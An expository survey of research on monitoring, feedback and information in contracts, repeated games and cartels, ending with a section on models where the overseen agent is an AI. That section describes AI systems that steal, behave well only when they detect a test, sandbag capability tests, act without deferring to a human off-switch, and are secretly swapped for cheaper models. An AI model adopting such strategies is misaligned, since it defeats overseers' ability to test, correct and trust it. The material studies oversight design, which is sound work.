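Often only the principal can judge how good the agent's work is. For example, an analyst and a manager can both count the pages in a report, but only the manager knows how useful it was. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2007) studies how to motivate an agent in this situation.

A principal who could save money by calling good work bad would always do so. The penalty for bad work therefore has to hurt the agent without benefiting the principal, which means destroying something of value. Fuchs mentions baseball teams that fine their players and give the money to charity.

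Suppose the job lasts two periods with the same log as before, but now only the principal sees the records. The principal could destroy 2.5 of the agent's pay after each bad record, which wastes 1 on average over the two periods. Fuchs shows that waiting until the end and imposing a penalty only if every record was bad is better. In this example the penalty is 12.5, but the chance of two bad records is only 4%, so the average waste is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the job lasted ten periods, because one threat motivates the agent in all of them.

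The threat works only if the agent doesn't know whether its first record was good. If it learns that the record was good, it can no longer incur the penalty, so it stops working. It has a strong reason to work if it learns that the record was bad, since working then lowers the expected penalty by 5. For an uninformed agent, working lowers the expected penalty by 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is just enough to cover the cost of effort.

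Fuchs proves that if the parties value present and future equally, the principal can't implement the best contract while giving the agent any informative feedback. If they discount the future, the later constraints have a little slack, so messages that reveal very little may be harmless.

When the relationship has no fixed end, the principal can threaten to fire the agent instead of destroying its pay. Fuchs finds that the parties lose nothing by using a contract that pays a constant wage with no bonuses and gives no feedback until the agent is fired. This may help explain why managers are reluctant to rate their employees, though managers could have other reasons, such as wanting to avoid an argument.

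### When feedback helps

According to Ostrizek (2019), in *Vague by Design*, Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico (2002) also showed that interim feedback on performance is not optimal when there is no learning about ability. Yet Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, cites studies in which 74% to 89% of business organizations had a formal feedback system.

Ederer studies two workers who compete for a promotion over two periods. The worker with the higher total output wins. The principal sees who is ahead after the first period and by how much, and has committed in advance either to tell both workers or to tell neither.

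When two workers compete over two periods, feedback after the first shows them whether the contest is close. If it is, extra effort in the second period could easily decide the result, so both try harder than they would without feedback. Both relax if one is far ahead, because extra effort probably won't matter. Whether feedback raises average effort depends on how quickly additional effort becomes more burdensome.

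For example, suppose close and lopsided contests are equally likely, and an extra unit of effort is worth 1 to a worker in a close contest and nothing in a lopsided one. Without feedback, its expected value is 0.5. Workers increase their effort until the cost of another unit equals its expected value.

| Cost of a little more effort | Second-period effort without feedback | Average second-period effort with feedback |
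|---|---|---|
| √e | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e² | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Feedback raises average effort when the marginal cost of effort rises at a slowing rate (first row) and lowers it when the marginal cost rises at an increasing rate (last row). In the last row, the extra effort in close contests is too small to make up for the lower effort in lopsided ones. It is hard to measure how the marginal cost rises in a real workplace, so the result gives a manager little practical guidance.

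Ederer finds that feedback is more useful when effort and ability are complements, meaning that effort produces more if the worker is able. Workers who learn that they are able work harder, while those who learn that they are less able do less. This raises average output in the second period because more of the effort comes from abler workers. Feedback also encourages effort in the first period, since each worker wants to look strong and discourage the other. The principal must weigh these benefits against the effort lost when feedback shows that one worker is far ahead.

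Feedback is also useful if the agent needs it to decide what to do next. According to Ederer, Manso (2007) showed that feedback is crucial when the principal wants workers to innovate.

A contest can also be designed so that feedback does little harm. Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues find in *Optimal Feedback in Contests* that the best contest in their setting keeps contestants fully informed of their own successes. The contest runs in cycles of fixed length. If anyone has succeeded by the end of a cycle, all the successful contestants share the prize equally. Otherwise, the organizer announces that nobody has succeeded and the contest starts again.

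### What it takes to keep a record secret

A principal may reveal the monitoring record through what it pays, even if it says nothing. Ostrizek gives the example of a worker whose bonus depends on a customer satisfaction score the worker never sees. A worker who receives the bonus learns that the score passed the threshold for it.

In Ostrizek's model, letting workers learn their ability from monitoring can be costly even if they never stop working. Suppose a worker succeeds with probability 0.2 without effort. With effort, an able worker succeeds with probability 0.6 and a less able one with probability 0.4. Effort costs 1, and both kinds of worker are equally common. If workers know their ability, the able ones need a bonus of 2.5 for success and the less able ones need 5, so average pay is 1.75. If they don't know it, they all need a bonus of 3.33, and average pay is 1.67.

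Ostrizek finds that if the principal can't postpone pay, it should deliberately use a vaguer evaluation at first, under which bad work never earns the bonus and good work only sometimes does. A worker who misses the bonus may then still be capable, and so doesn't become so pessimistic that only a very large bonus would motivate them. If the principal could record performance secretly and commit to paying at the end of the relationship, it would do better to evaluate the work as precisely as possible and reveal nothing until then.

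Delaying pay helps less if the agent can discover the result another way. Ely and colleagues consider an agent who has some chance of learning about its success immediately, whatever the principal does. In the earlier example, if that chance is 50%, the principal's payoff falls from 8.5 to 7.7, so it loses half of what it gained from silence. The principal can offer a smaller reward during the silent phase, but the agent also stops working sooner on average.

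The principal also has to avoid treating the agent differently depending on what the monitoring shows. In the version with costly monitoring, the principal stops checking after a success, so an agent who notices that nobody is checking will stop working. The same could happen if a manager starts discussing a promotion or gives the next important client to somebody else.

Even occasional praise can be a problem. In the two-period example with a bonus for two good records, telling the agent about a good first record would do no immediate harm, because the agent would keep working. But if the principal always passed on good news, the agent would correctly take silence as bad news and stop working. To prevent this, the principal has to stay silent after both good and bad records, and the agent has to believe that it will. Ederer's model assumes that the principal is committed to its feedback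 policy and reports truthfully, so this difficulty does not arise there.

However careful the principal is, it reveals some information. Fuchs points out that an agent can infer something from not having been fired. If the principal in our example fired everyone with two bad records, an agent who had worked in both periods and kept its job would raise its estimate of the chance that its first record was good from 80% to 83%.

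Fixed review dates can limit the effect of such inferences. Fuchs describes contracts in which the principal evaluates the agent only at regular intervals and, if it keeps the agent, clears the agent's record. What the agent learns at one review then does not affect the next, so it has the same reason to work as before. These contracts are close to fully efficient when both parties are very patient. When they are less patient, the principal could usually provide the same incentives more efficiently by remembering earlier records, but it would again have to keep them secret.

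## Agreements enforced only by future dealings

Many agreements hold without a court to enforce them. For example, two businesses that refer customers to each other keep their word because each would rather continue the arrangement than cheat once and lose it. The prospect of future cooperation motivates them, as pay does in a contract. Better data on past conduct usually make such agreements easier to sustain, but there are important exceptions.

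### When everybody sees the same signal

Suppose two partners play a repeated prisoners' dilemma, choosing each period whether to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. Each earns 1 per period if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. These are averages, so neither can be sure from its own earnings what the other did. After each period, both see a public signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperated, 0.3 if only one defected and 0.7 if both defected.

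The partners could agree that after a bad signal, a coin toss they both see will decide whether they stop cooperating for good. Defecting gains a partner 0.5 now and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.2, so to deter this, a bad signal must reduce each partner's expected future earnings by at least 2.5. Bad signals occur 10% of the time even when both cooperate, so the smallest sufficient loss lowers each partner's average earnings by 0.25 per period, to 0.75.

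Now suppose a sharper signal is bad with probabilities 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8. A bad signal now has to lower each partner's payoff by only 2, and it occurs half as often as before when both cooperate, so each partner earns 0.9. The old signal is a garbling of this one, since relabeling 6% of good signals as bad and 14% of bad ones as good gives the old probabilities.

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that the set of equilibrium payoffs in such games can only expand when the signal improves in Blackwell's sense. The result covers pure strategies, in which nobody randomizes. Kim and Obara (2023), in *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games*, explain that players can achieve any equilibrium payoffs they can reach with pure strategies in a perfect public equilibrium, where their actions depend only on the history of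 public signals.

The replication argument works here even though nobody can commit. After each sharp signal, the partners use a public random draw to produce a signal like the old one, and base their later conduct on that alone. Each action then leads to the same average future earnings as before. If one partner ignores the sharp signal, the other gains nothing by acting on it, because the first partner's next move depends only on the draw. By contrast, the manager who forgives bad luck benefits from acting on the extra data whatever anyone else does.

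Kim and Obara show that very patient players can also benefit from some signals that Blackwell's order leaves unranked. Suppose the sharper signal appears only half the time, and otherwise the partners see nothing. The loss from a bad signal must then be 4 instead of 2, but bad signals come half as often, so cooperation is still worth 0.9 per period.

The partners can impose a loss of 4 only if their discount factor δ, the value today of 1 received next period, is high enough. If δ is 0.8, future cooperation under the intermittent signal is worth 0.9 × 0.8/0.2 = 3.6, so even ending it for good is too small a loss. The old signal still works, because it requires a loss of only 2.5 and future cooperation under it is worth 3. If δ is 0.9, future cooperation under the intermittent signal is worth 8.1, so the partners can impose the loss of 4, and they do better than with the old signal.

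### Strategies that depend on one's own past actions

Kandori's guarantee does not extend to private strategies, in which a player's choices depend on their own hidden past actions as well as on public signals. In *Less is More* (2003), Kandori and Obara present a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which the set of equilibrium payoffs expands and approaches full efficiency as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' hidden actions. In *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (2006), they find that players can sometimes use information better with private strategies.

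For example, suppose each of our two partners occasionally defects in secret, as a test. If the signal is bad while a partner is testing, that partner stops cooperating for a while. It ignores bad signals in all other periods. The tests have to be secret because a partner that knew when the other was testing could safely defect the rest of the time.

Write q for the chance of a bad signal after a lone defection. During a test, the other partner's defection raises the chance of a bad signal from q to 0.7. If the tests are rare and the partners very patient, the tests themselves cost almost nothing, and with a suitable rule for resuming cooperation each partner earns about

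1 − 0.5q/(0.7 − q).

Under the public agreement, where any bad signal can end cooperation, each earns 1 − 0.05/(q − 0.1), as long as this is positive.

| Chance of a bad signal after a lone defection | Payoff under the public agreement | Payoff with secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.92 |

In the last row, the signal can no longer detect a lone defection, so the public agreement fails. The signal has become more sensitive to a second defection, however, and secret tests work best there because a partner that is testing almost never mistakes an honest partner for a cheat.

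None of the signals in the table is a garbling of another, so the example does not show that adding noise helps. But private strategies undermine the replication argument. If a partner's next move depends on what it secretly did last time, a precise signal helps the other partner predict that move. The partners can still randomize publicly to imitate a noisier signal, but each will still have seen the precise one and can use it to make that prediction.

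Kamada and Kominers (2010), in *Information can wreck cooperation*, give a related example in which each player receives its own signals. The set of achievable payoffs may shrink when players learn more about what their opponents can observe.

### Choosing a better moment to cheat

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) separates three effects of giving colluding firms more information. It helps them detect cheating and adjust their prices to market conditions, but it also helps each firm choose when and how to cheat.

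The paper illustrates the last effect with two sellers who must each fill a cart with either ice cream or umbrellas before going to a park. Ice cream sells only on sunny days and umbrellas only on rainy ones, and sun and rain are equally likely. A seller earns 100 if it alone has the right good for the weather, and each seller earns 30 if both have it.

Without a forecast, one seller can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each earns 50 on average. Neither wants to switch, because a seller who copied the other would earn 30 half the time, or 15 on average. With a reliable forecast, both bring the good that will sell, and each earns only 30.

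If the sellers meet every day, they might still keep to separate goods despite the forecast. On a sunny day, the umbrella seller earns nothing by keeping to the agreement and 30 by breaking it. Breaking it reduces later earnings from 50 a day to 30, so the seller keeps to it only if

20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 30,

which requires δ to be at least 0.6. Without the forecast, the same division of goods works however impatient they are.

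Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result concerns firms that divide up a market. Each firm can produce most cheaply for its home market, and the most profitable agreement is for every firm to charge the monopoly price at home and stay out of the others' markets. The firms can always detect an intruder, know enough about home demand to set their own prices, and can observe one another's costs. More information about rivals' prices and sales therefore doesn't help them enforce the agreement or set better prices, but it does tell a firm considering entering another's market where demand is high and what price it would have to undercut.

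The agreement lasts only if each firm keeps to it even when most tempted to break it. A firm with better data can tailor its prices to each market, which raises its largest possible gain from cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, as a result, the lowest discount factor at which the agreement can be sustained never falls, and usually rises, as the data become more informative.

In one example, ten firms each have their own market, and every firm sees total industry sales. Demand in each market is either high or low, with an 80% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. With the example's demand levels and costs, the monopoly price is 1.6 where demand was last low and 1.9 where it was last high. A cheating firm that sees only total sales can't tell which markets last had high demand, so it does best by charging just under 1.6 in all of them, for an average profit of 1.14 per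 market. If it can also see each rival's prices and sales, it can charge just under 1.9 in the markets where demand was last high, which raises the average to 1.34. The firms then need a discount factor of about 0.81 to sustain the agreement, compared with 0.79 when they see only the total.

By design, this result leaves out the benefits of information. In another example, firms may fail to notice an intruder. Better monitoring makes intrusions easier to detect but also more profitable, so an intermediate amount is best. When firms need information about other markets to set their own prices, the best amount of information increases with their patience.

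Information can also hurt when market conditions never change. Suppose a firm will charge a low price, which keeps a rival out, only if it can charge a high price in the next period. A rival that sees the low price knows that a high one is coming, so it enters. If an intermediary privately tells the firm when to charge each price, the rival knows only that a high price is 50% likely, and stays out. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof, this works for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. They say a more complicated scheme would widen the range, but the example mainly shows that the effect is possible.

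Kandori's argument for better information fails when signals are private, because nobody can make a firm act only on a less precise version of what it has seen. Public information can also be harmful if it concerns future conditions. Kim and Obara report that Kloosterman found in 2015 that the set of equilibrium payoffs can shrink when a public signal better predicts the next state. For example, partners who learn that business will soon collapse have less to lose by cheating now.

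The benefit of secrecy is small if the parties are patient enough. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) compares public signals with signals that only a committed principal or mediator sees. When each player has a finite number of actions, the shortfall from full efficiency under public signals shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Hiding the signals can reduce the shortfall further by at most a factor proportional to √(−log(1 − δ)), which grows very slowly as δ approaches 1. Raising δ from 0.99 to 0.9999 cuts the shortfall under public signals to a tenth, while √(−log(1 − δ)) grows only from about 2.1 to 3.0. The results assume that no signal rules out an action, and they cover a principal with one agent as well as groups of players.

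### Cartels that shared only totals

Several European cartels collected sales figures from their members but showed them only the total. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, who cite European Commission decisions and surveys of them, members of the isostatic graphite cartel in Italy passed around a calculator. Each firm secretly added its own sales, and then everyone saw the sum. A firm could work out its own market share but not anyone else's. In the plasterboard cartel, an independent consultant added up the figures.

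The copper plumbing tubes cartel shared less detailed data as its methods improved. At first, one person compiled each producer's deliveries by country in a spreadsheet. From January 1998, the members reported to a statistical bureau that returned only aggregate figures. The cartel also protected its main producers' home markets, and until at least 1995 separate national certification labels made foreign tubes easy to notice. These conditions are close to those in Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result.

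The wider evidence is thin. In one survey, three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals also divided up markets or customers, compared with ten of the other 20, but the difference is not statistically significant. Firms may also have been more willing to report their sales honestly if rivals would see only the total. Sugaya and Wolitzky reply that some cartels could audit their members' books and so did not have to rely on honest reports. Their explanation would still apply to those cartels.

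### When better evidence makes a promise worthless

The cartel and secret-test examples require at least two parties that can cheat each other. Better data can also destroy an agreement between one employer and one worker, because the employer may then lose less by breaking a promise.

Suppose a firm promises a bonus b for good work that it can recognize but a court can't. The firm earns G a year if the worker trusts it. If it breaks its promise, the worker will never trust it again, and it earns F a year from the best contract a court will enforce. With an interest rate of r, the firm pays the bonus if

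(G − F)/r ≥ b, or F ≤ G − rb.

Suppose the firm earns a profit of G = 10 per period when it keeps its promise to pay a bonus of b = 40, and the interest rate r is 10% per period. Let F be its profit per period under the enforceable contract alone. The firm keeps its promise if F is no more than 6. If a new performance measure raises F from 0 to 7, the firm would rather break its promise, and the worker knows this. If a smaller bonus would not be enough to get good work, the firm has to use the enforceable contract, and its profit falls from 10 to 7. A measure good enough to raise F above 10 would leave the firm better off than it was before the measure.

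*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) shows that if an enforceable contract works well enough, it can make every informal bonus impossible, even one that would otherwise have produced the ideal amount of effort. The firm would like to promise never to use the new measure on which the contract is based, but after breaking its word about a bonus, it would benefit from using it. The worker would have no reason to refuse an enforceable contract that pays as well as any other job. Kandori's result doesn't rule this out, because it compares signals within the same game, whereas a measure that courts accept adds a new contract to the game.

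In the model, the worker's effort a is the probability of making a contribution worth 1, and this effort costs the worker γa². Effort also improves a result that a court can verify, but by an amount that varies from day to day. The worker knows how much effort will improve the result each day, so a bonus for that result leads to too much effort on some days and too little on others. The variance v of this effect measures how distorted the result is.

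In a 1993 working paper, Baker and colleagues calculate that adding an informal bonus b to the best enforceable contract raises the firm's profit by

[b(2 − b)/(4γ)] · v/(1 + v).

This must be at least rb, or the firm will break its promise. Even a tiny informal bonus is therefore possible only if v/(1 + v) > 2γr. With the paper's values of γ = 3 and r = 8%, v must exceed 12/13, or about 0.92.

This condition assumes that the enforceable contract is profitable by itself. If it isn't, a firm that breaks its promise has to shut down. A slightly better measure then makes the relationship more valuable without making the promise less costly to break. The table applies their formulas to a contribution worth 100 and a worker who could earn 2 elsewhere.

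| Distortion of the verifiable measure (v) | Largest useful informal bonus | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| So large that the measure is useless | 69 | 5.6 |
| 3.2 | 74 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 56 | 5.3 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.3 |

Improving the measure helps at first, then cuts the firm's profit by more than half. The firm does not recover the loss until the measure is almost perfect.

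By contrast, better data that only the firm and the worker can judge make the promise of an informal bonus more valuable without giving the firm a better contract to fall back on. Baker and colleagues find that this bonus grows as the supervisor's own assessment becomes more accurate.

At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, the two kinds of incentive may have supported each other. Its workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a yearly bonus based on supervisors' ratings. The bonuses came to roughly twice the firm's after-tax profit, so the firm had a lot to gain by not paying them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the piece rates made workers so productive that the firm didn't want to risk losing their trust. That fits the top rows of the table, but we can't tell from this case how large the bonuses would have been without the piece rates.

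## Models in which the overseen agent is an AI system

A principal may be able to learn things about an AI system that it could never learn about a person. It might read the system's source code, or run a copy of the system and watch what the copy does. Several recent papers study how this access changes what the principal can achieve.

### Running a copy first

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. The simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, and the simulator then makes its best reply. The other player doesn't find out about the simulation in time to react.

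In one trust game, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage the money. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble could have programmed it to steal all $150,000. Alice expects this, so she leaves her money in the bank and neither gains anything.

Bobble then shares the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. She won't do so every time, because simulating an assistant that was certain to cooperate would waste $7,000. In the new equilibrium, Bobble programs the assistant to steal with probability 7%. If Alice trusts it without simulating, she loses an average of $7,000 to theft, which is exactly what a simulation costs. Alice simulates with probability 5/6, so a thieving assistant earns Bobble an average of 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000,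 the same as an honest one. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away, still exists.

When simulation gets cheaper, Bobble steals less often, with a probability of 1% if a simulation costs $1,000. Alice still simulates with a probability of 5/6, because that is what keeps Bobble indifferent between stealing and not stealing. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation typically adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had without it.

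### When the agent gains from being seen

Simulation can also hurt the principal. In Kovařík and colleagues' commitment game, the principal chooses U or D and the agent chooses L or R. The table shows the principal's payoff first.

| | Agent plays L | Agent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Principal plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Principal plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the agent plays L, which earns it 1 more than R whatever the principal does. The principal's best reply is D, which gives the principal 2 and the agent 1.

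Now suppose the principal always simulates the agent, at no cost. The principal's best reply to L is D, which gives the agent 1, and its best reply to R is U, which gives the agent 2. The agent therefore plays R, and the principal's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

Simulation in effect lets the agent move first. Because the principal can now see the agent's choice, playing R influences the principal's move. A principal that could commit to playing D whatever the simulation showed would lose nothing, since the agent would then get 1 from L and 0 from R, so it would choose L. But if the agent did play R, carrying out this threat would lower the principal's payoff by 1. Without commitment, the threat is therefore not credible, like the threat to dismiss an able worker who had bad luck.

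Letting the principal decide whether to simulate only partly solves the problem. If simulation is free but optional, the old equilibrium survives, because a principal that is sure the agent will play L learns nothing by simulating. But that equilibrium is fragile. If there is any chance that the agent will play R by mistake, the principal should simulate, and an agent that expects to be simulated will play R on purpose.

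Charging for simulation doesn't remove the bad equilibrium either. If a simulation costs 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which the agent plays R 90% of the time, and the principal simulates half the time, otherwise plays U, and gets an average payoff of 0.9. If the principal is paid to simulate, it always does, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

Sometimes cheap simulation leaves both sides worse off. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who can earn 100 each from a startup, with the first partner then protecting the profits with a four-letter password. The second has almost no chance of guessing it and would go to jail for a wrong guess. But if the second partner could cheaply simulate the first, he could predict the password and take the money. The first partner expects this and refuses to start the business.

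### Agents that randomize

An AI system might use a source of randomness that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes that simulation reveals only the probability of each action.

This removes the benefit of simulation in the simple trust game. In their version, cooperation earns each side 20, while theft costs Alice 100 and earns the other side 100. Alice is just willing to trust a robot that cooperates with probability 5/6. The robot's owner has no reason to offer one that cooperates more often, so Alice gains nothing from a simulation and won't pay for it. She again expects theft and walks away.

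Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also choose partial trust, which gives each side 10 if the robot cooperates and limits her loss to 25 if it doesn't. To persuade her to trust it fully, the robot has to cooperate about 88% of the time, and she then gains 5.9 on average. If a simulation costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially, while the robot's owner sometimes sends a robot that always steals. In this equilibrium, Alice gains 3.4 on average and the owner gains 17.2.

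Randomness also solves the startup's problem, because the first partner can generate the password at random, and a simulation then reveals only that it is random. In the commitment game, however, a look that is free and certain leaves the principal even worse off when the agent can randomize. The agent can play L a third of the time and R otherwise, which is just enough R for the principal to reply with U, and the principal's payoff falls to 2/3.

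### Tests the agent can't recognize

A simulation is useful only if the agent behaves the same way there as in reality. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) warn that this may be hard to arrange as AI systems become more capable.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes problems in which a tester may put an agent through several tests and deploys it only if it behaves well in each. The agent can't tell a test from deployment and doesn't remember earlier tests. Suppose it earns 1 if it behaves well in deployment, 3 if it misbehaves there, and nothing if it fails a test. If the agent could recognize the tests, it would pass them all and then misbehave in deployment.

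An agent that can't recognize them has to behave well with the same probability g every time. If there is one test before deployment, its average payoff is

g[g + 3(1 − g)],

which is highest when g is 0.75. With two tests, the payoff is g²[g + 3(1 − g)], which is highest when g is 1. The second test therefore makes the agent behave well all the time, although it would still prefer to misbehave.

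*Friend or Foe* (2025) summarizes a similar result from a 2024 model by Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen. If the AI has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough hidden tests, the principal does as well as it would with no incentive problem. Some misaligned systems eventually slip up in a test, and others behave well to avoid detection.

These tests give the principal more data without the harm seen in the commitment game, partly because the tester follows a fixed rule. They also depend on the agent learning very little about whether it is being tested. If it can recognize even the last step as deployment, the tests give it no reason to behave well at that step.

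### A better-informed human and a less deferential AI

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an AI assistant and its user receive the same payoff but have different information. The assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for the user to decide whether to let it act or switch it off.

In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), the human knows everything the AI knows, so the AI never loses by waiting for the human's decision. Garber and colleagues show that it can lose by waiting when each side knows something the other doesn't.

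They also show that better information for either side never lowers the payoff from the best joint plan. As in the replication argument, the better-informed side can add noise to what it sees and follow the old plan. Neither side needs to commit to the plan, because any departure that helped one would help both.

However, the best plan may change in ways the human did not expect. Suppose the assistant has code that would delete files for the user. Only the assistant knows whether the code is type A or type B, and only the human knows the version of the computer's operating system. All six combinations are equally likely. The table shows the shared payoff from running the code; not running it gives 0.

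| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. The human then allows the code on version 2.0 and blocks it on the others, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the human can see the whole version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and wait only with type B. A human whom the assistant consults then knows that the code is type B, so blocks it on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff is

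(1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 1.33.

Better information has raised the payoff by a third, but the assistant now waits only half as often. If it always waited, the human on version 1.0 couldn't tell the two types apart and would block both, losing the payoff of 1 from type A. The average payoff would then be 1.17.

The human hasn't lost an outcome or any payoff here, in the senses defined at the start. An assistant that always waits is still possible, and with the better information it earns 1.17 instead of 1, but another plan has a higher payoff.

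The new plan may not be better if the payoff omits something the human values. Suppose the human also values having the final say, at v for each decision. Always waiting is then worth 7/6 + v, while the other plan is worth 4/3 + v/2, so the human should prefer an assistant that always waits if v is more than 1/3. Garber and colleagues point out that payoff functions often fail to capture everything people want, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximize one may still be a concern.

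There is no simple way to use information to make the AI defer more. In another of their examples, giving the AI less information also makes it wait less often. Adding one message to the set it can send the human can cut its waiting from always to almost never. But if it can tell the human everything it has seen, always waiting is again one of the best plans.

### Paying for inspections

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who pays an AI company according to the quality of its answers. The company is the strategic agent, and it can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. The customer first sees a rough signal, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a closer inspection.

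The cost of inspection can cancel the customer's entire gain from a good model. Suppose a good model costs the company 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer, while a bad model costs nothing and is worth nothing. If the customer can tell them apart only through an inspection that costs 1, the customer pays 1 for the inspection and 1 to cover the company's cost, which equals the model's value of 2.

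A customer that can commit to random inspections can make them rare and pay more when it finds the good model, much as rare audits are enough when penalties are severe. Inspecting 1% of the time and paying 100 cuts the average cost of inspection to 0.01. Inspecting even less often and paying more would cut it further, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues regard such contracts as unrealistic and consider cases where the customer can't commit to how often it will inspect, or where an inspection can never raise the company's pay.

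In one of their examples, the company can use a good model that costs it 1 or either of two free models. A good first signal is evidence against one free model, and a good inspection result is evidence against the other. Each inspection costs the customer 1. The table shows the customer's average spending, including inspections, needed to get the company to use the good model.

| What the customer can commit to | Chance of inspection after a good signal | Average cost |
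|---|---|---|
| Payments, and always or never inspecting each signal | 100% | 6.6 |
| Payments and random inspections that can't raise pay | 62.5% | 6.375 |
| Payments only | 52.5% | 6.315 |
| Payments and random inspections, with no limit on pay | As low as it likes | Just over 6 |

In Strausz's model, a principal without commitment had no reason to check an agent that was certain to work. Here the payments give the customer a reason to inspect. In the third row, after a good signal, the customer owes about 10.5 if it doesn't inspect. If it does, it pays 1 for the inspection and then owes 15.9 with probability 0.6, for an expected total of about 10.5. Because the expected costs are equal, the customer is willing to inspect some of the time.

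Saig and colleagues prove that the same actions are implementable under all four sets of rules, so the rules affect only the cost. Part of their proof uses the replication argument that a customer can inspect an answer, ignore the result and pay what it would have paid without inspecting. This works because the customer is always committed to its payments, even when it isn't committed to inspecting.

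They also calculated contracts from benchmark data on three older OpenAI models. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only short answers, paying $0.47 if an answer beat a reference answer, and paid $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. This left the customer 14% better off than the best contract that didn't adapt to the first signal. No company responded to these contracts, so the figures are the theoretical model's predictions for realistic data and don't show how a provider would behave.

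### Testing what a model can do

A principal may also want to know an AI system's abilities before deciding what to let it do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who knows neither the AI's goals nor its abilities. A system can hide abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging), but it can't fake abilities it lacks.

The value of testing depends on how a system's ability relates to its goals. In one example, if more capable systems have goals closer to the designer's, the designer does as well as if it knew the system's type. It can give more freedom to systems that pass harder tests, because less trustworthy systems can't pass them. If more capable systems have goals further from the designer's, testing is useless, because the designer would want to restrict systems that did well, and capable systems would therefore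 do badly on purpose. The designer's best option is then to give every system the same permissions.

Even in the second case the tests do no harm, because the designer has committed in advance to how it will use them. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this approach to relationships that last many periods. More informative monitoring again gives a committed designer more options, although the designer may do better by not revealing everything the monitoring shows.

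### Goals, reasoning and the rules of the game

Garber and colleagues' guarantee that information never lowers the payoff depends on the human and the AI having the same goals. If the agent in the commitment game had the principal's payoffs, it would play L, both would get 2, and simulation would do no harm. But its payoffs differ, so it uses the principal's information against the principal. Bergemann and colleagues treat an AI's goals as unknown because people don't yet understand well how training shapes them.

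The guarantee also requires the human to reason correctly about the AI's behavior. Garber and colleagues prove that better information can lower the payoff if the human ignores what the AI reveals by waiting. Suppose that, on version 1.1 in the file example, type A is worth 4 and type B is worth −3. The assistant runs type A without asking. A human who sees only the first digit blocks type B on both 1.0 and 1.1, and the average payoff is 1.83. A human who sees the full number allows code on version 1.1 because it is worth 0.5 on average, forgetting that the assistant asks only about type B. The average payoff falls to 1.33, whereas a human who took the assistant's behavior into account would have kept it at 1.83.

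An AI can be deterred from asking for help if its operator ignores what the request reveals. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can tell whether a shelf is about to collapse, though its operator can't. Taking an item from the shelf is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. Going ahead is therefore worth 49 on average, so an operator who relies on that estimate will approve even if the robot asks. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. An operator who understood that the robot asks only about bad shelves would stop it.

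AI systems don't always reason as the models assume. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tested an AI agent that sends a signal to a user, who then decides whether to delegate a task to it. When the agent had to write down the payoff it expected from each signal before choosing, it acted on those figures 95% of the time. When it instead had to predict how the user would respond, most of its shortfall from the best possible payoff came from failing to act on its own prediction. How well these models describe an AI system may therefore depend on the prompt.

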